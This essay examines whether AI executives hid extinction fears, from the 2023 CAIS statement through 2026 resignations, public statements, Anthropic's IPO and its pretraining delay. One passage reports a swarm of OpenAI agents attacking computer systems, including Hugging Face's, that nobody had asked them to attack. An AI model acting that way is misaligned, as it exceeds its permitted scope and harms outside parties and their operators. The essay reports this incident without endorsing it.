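Mike Laws of Columbia Journalism Review asked whether it was fair for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to criticise people who sounded the alarm about their own invention, since veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had founded the Bulletin in 1945. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, answered that it published a variety of views and that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to act. Laws's comparison favours the signatories, but Altman, Hassabis and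 Amodei were still running their AI companies, while the Bulletin's founders were former members of the Manhattan Project.

Lazar and colleagues come closest to addressing the remark when they guess at what the signatories believed. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to be "a way off yet" and to need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They give no evidence for this. If they are right, the signatories could still have worried privately, as Hendrycks described, but the worry was milder and more distant than the word "extinction" suggests.

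### A signatory who did not believe it

A signature on the statement may reveal little about what the signer believes. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but within two days he regretted signing. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote on 1 June. He had read the sentence as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him, and he conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison.

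Bruce Schneier's mistake came from signing with an earlier argument of his own in mind. In April, at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, he had argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of governance, and had named AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons among the dangers. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he had written that he was "less worried about AI" and regarded the fear of it more as a mirror of society than as a sign of things to come. He did worry about catastrophes involving AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and because a single flaw can expose every system of the same kind. But he expected to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived.

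Schneier did not have the fear that his signature supposedly revealed, and his real opinion had been available in a book for five years. In October 2023 his blog carried an essay, *AI Risks*, which attacked "doomsaying" and a "tech elite that has enormous power to shape the conversation". Some of its targets had presumably signed the same statement as he had.

Schneier's case shows that when CAIS confirmed a signature by email, it verified who had signed but not what that person believed. He was only one of more than 350 signatories and not an industry leader, so his case doesn't refute what Roose reported or show that many others misread the statement.

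Other signatories had read the sentence correctly but still meant very different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, told Fast Company Middle East that it sounded true whether one thought the problem was more or less under control or that AGI would kill everyone by default. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". The economist Garett Jones, whom Mowshowitz quotes, admired the word "mitigating" because halving a small risk mitigates it. He also noted that pandemics and nuclear war cover a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz objected that "extinction" is not at all ambiguous about outcomes. He is right about the text, but the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war had still misled Schneier.

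Another reader in Mowshowitz's round-up, George McGowan, suspected that the statement's wording was the strongest that all the important signatories would accept. If so, the least worried of them determined how strong it could be, and a much more worried executive who signed it revealed only part of her concern.

A commenter on the forum announcement of the statement went further than Hendrycks, writing that the top 350 people had "come clean" and that none of them could go back and deny having said that AI could cause extinction. "Come clean" is harsher than "come out" because it implies that people should have admitted something earlier. The commenter added that this "might not be true, or it might not stick", because signatories could still back out. After Schneier, who would have put the probability close to zero, had more or less backed out, someone else in the thread suggested that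 a survey of the signatories' probabilities would have been more useful than a petition.

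## How the claim of private fear returned, 2024 to 2026

After the 2023 statement, people at AI companies kept reporting that they or their colleagues were holding back concerns. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction, and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Such agreements would still bind a nervous employee even if the 2023 statement's famous signatories showed her that others shared her concerns. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

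Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, addressed a different kind of reticence in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged worried people, especially those in AI policy, to say what they believe without sounding ashamed of it. Most of them had already admitted to some worry but were toning it down.

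In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, signed this one too. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed when it launched. Their absence is weak evidence about how worried they were, because a ban would have stopped work their companies were doing.

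### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. One post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes in full, closely resembles Hendrycks's remark. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately".

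Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

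Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely he thought literal extinction was, but found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying".

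The chief executives were also voicing concern in public. According to Axios, just before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned that AI was entering a frightening phase. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) adds that Hassabis backed the call more cautiously and the White House pushed back. Within days, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the three best-known chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement, had all publicly supported some kind of slowdown.

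### Coxon's claim beside the remark

| | Hendrycks, May 2023 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | head of the nonprofit that published the statement | researcher who had just left Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI |
| About whom | "some industry leaders", in Roose's paraphrase | "many executives and senior researchers" |
| What they hid | their concerns, voiced "only in private" | the strength of their fear |
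| Source of knowledge | not given; probably talks with signatories | what he heard from colleagues |
| Confirmation by named people | none in Roose or O'Brien | several on the fear, none on a particular executive |

The claims differ most in what the leaders were supposedly hiding. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that serious industry leaders were already "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. So he thought only that they sounded calmer in the press than among colleagues, not that they had kept quiet. Altman's 2015 blog post and Legg's 2011 interview are strong evidence against the claim that leaders voiced their fears "only in private", but not against Coxon's version.

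Coxon was describing people he had worked with, but he named no one in the post. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for just four months, so his view of the industry was narrower than "three years at both" companies suggests. He also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which seems to conflict with his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. If both are right, either the fear at OpenAI was mostly among people more senior than the staff he had in mind, or much of what he heard came from his four months at Anthropic.

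Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic were afraid. Neither described an executive telling a reporter one thing and a colleague another, although Marks's point about seniority makes it more likely that executives were afraid too. Amodei came closest to confirming that executives did this. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog (paddo, 2026). He could have been agreeing about the danger but not about the claim regarding executives and the press.

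Paddo, following Mowshowitz, calls the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they have hidden once enough others do. In the earlier example of the office of ten colleagues, Coxon would be the one who speaks first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests a less flattering mechanism, the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also make people overestimate how many others agree with them, which is the opposite of pluralistic ignorance.

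For the staff who replied, the first explanation fits better. Turner wrote that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, so he can hardly have got the idea from Coxon. But his work as an alignment researcher had also made his concern fairly obvious, so his reply revealed little. The replies also cannot show what share of the staff agreed with Coxon, because employees who thought he was wrong had less reason to join in.

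The second explanation may fit the public better. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within about a day, by Axios's count. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg, who attributes part of the difference to growing public anger about data centres in 2026. Coxon's audience was more receptive than Leike's, but that has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

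### Why there was still a gap to report

A person can publicly admit a risk and still understate its size. The 2023 statement gave no probability, so readers could tell that the signatories were worried, but not how worried.

The same thing happened in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. They were speaking publicly about the risk, but the statement does not mention extinction, and a reader would not have guessed from it that the head of alignment at Anthropic thought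 there was more than a one in ten chance of everyone dying.

Amodei had openly defended careful phrasing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their language, which resembled that of religion or science fiction, had made a backlash inevitable. An executive who took this advice might well sound calmer than he felt without saying anything false. Coxon's complaint describes much the same behaviour but leaves out the good reason for it.

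True statements about the same risk can also sound very different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that "with the right choices" the risks of AI can be made very small. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of extinction is 1% if companies and governments choose well and 30% if they don't, and that they have a 60% chance of choosing well. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%. She could truthfully tell a reporter that the risk is very small if companies and governments choose well, and privately tell a colleague that it is about one in eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how Amodei's sentence and Hubinger's estimate could be consistent.

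Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei "has to take this position". Anthropic's strategy is to build powerful AI carefully and draw its competitors towards better practices, which Mowshowitz argues makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may sincerely believe that it can. But if he stopped believing it, he would have to give up the strategy or keep quiet, so his public optimism is weak evidence of what he privately believes.

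Some of the gap may also have been new. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. If fear inside the companies rose sharply within a few months, private conversation would have changed before interviews and official statements did. In that case Coxon was describing a recent lag rather than what was left of the silence Hendrycks described.

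By then people had also begun to forget the 2023 statement, and its list of signatories could create common knowledge only among those who remembered it. Axios wrote of the September warnings that "Calling this unprecedented would be a gross understatement", although the heads of three leading companies had signed the statement about extinction more than three years earlier. Lichtenberg's list of previous warnings starts with Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 and leaves out the statement, which was published that month. Amodei also looked back to 2023, but he mentioned the pause letter instead.

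In November 2026, the statement's own page, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, still carried the line about concerns being difficult to voice, though CAIS may just have left the old text alone. Hendrycks does not appear to have commented publicly on the remark since 2023, but his tone towards the industry has changed since he spoke up for insiders who feared extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which came out the day after Coxon resigned, he warned about utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize well-being regardless of who enjoys it. He wrote that they "might risk human extinction" to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

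### What the companies stood to gain

Critics again suspected a sales pitch, this time while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering (IPO), and Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios, critics accused both companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms.

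Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation at Anthropic because he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing the company of recklessness was unlikely to raise its price. Drake Thomas, who was staying at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would really do so once the IPO brought in billions. Coxon's word is stronger evidence of sincere fear than Thomas's promise because Coxon had already given up his Anthropic shares.

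The content of the warnings is also hard to explain as marketing. Calling a product immensely powerful may attract investors, but Hubinger wrote something close to "We have no plan for controlling it", which is a strange thing to tell investors a few weeks before an offering.

Some sceptics accepted that the fear was real. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's prediction "absolutely preposterous" but blames the environment he worked in rather than a wish to sell anything. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats private fear as evidence of danger, because people who spend all day with worried colleagues may become worried for that reason alone. A few days earlier, Axios had answered the charge of hype by saying that its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked" and had seen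 models the public had not. These conversations are good evidence that the fear existed, but not that it was justified, and Axios conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but thought his moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was "very concerned about all this" but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest offering on record.

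### Whether a worried leader could stop

In 2023, critics had asked why executives who feared extinction didn't shut down their data centres. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* raises the same objection to the companies of 2026. In his September essay, Amodei belatedly answered the objection as it applied to 2023. A pause made little sense then, he wrote, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

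On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He wrote that no incident had prompted it. He also said the delay would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

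So one company could slow down without waiting for its rivals, which defenders of the 2023 signatories had made sound nearly pointless. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its researchers can spend those weeks finding better methods, which will presumably benefit the run that starts in January.

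Lifland's group expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next one. Its median estimate was that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the delays are small given how fast Anthropic was moving. Some weeks earlier, ABC News reports, the nonprofit METR had estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

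The delay is weak evidence of fear, since an executive who felt none might still give up three days for good publicity. Investors didn't punish Amodei for it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons. On the other hand, an executive who wanted to sell shares by looking cautious would more likely have announced the delay before the IPO than eleven days after it.

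Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he added that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had written that the company was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei evidently did not consider this a reason to stop, and he has not said what would be.
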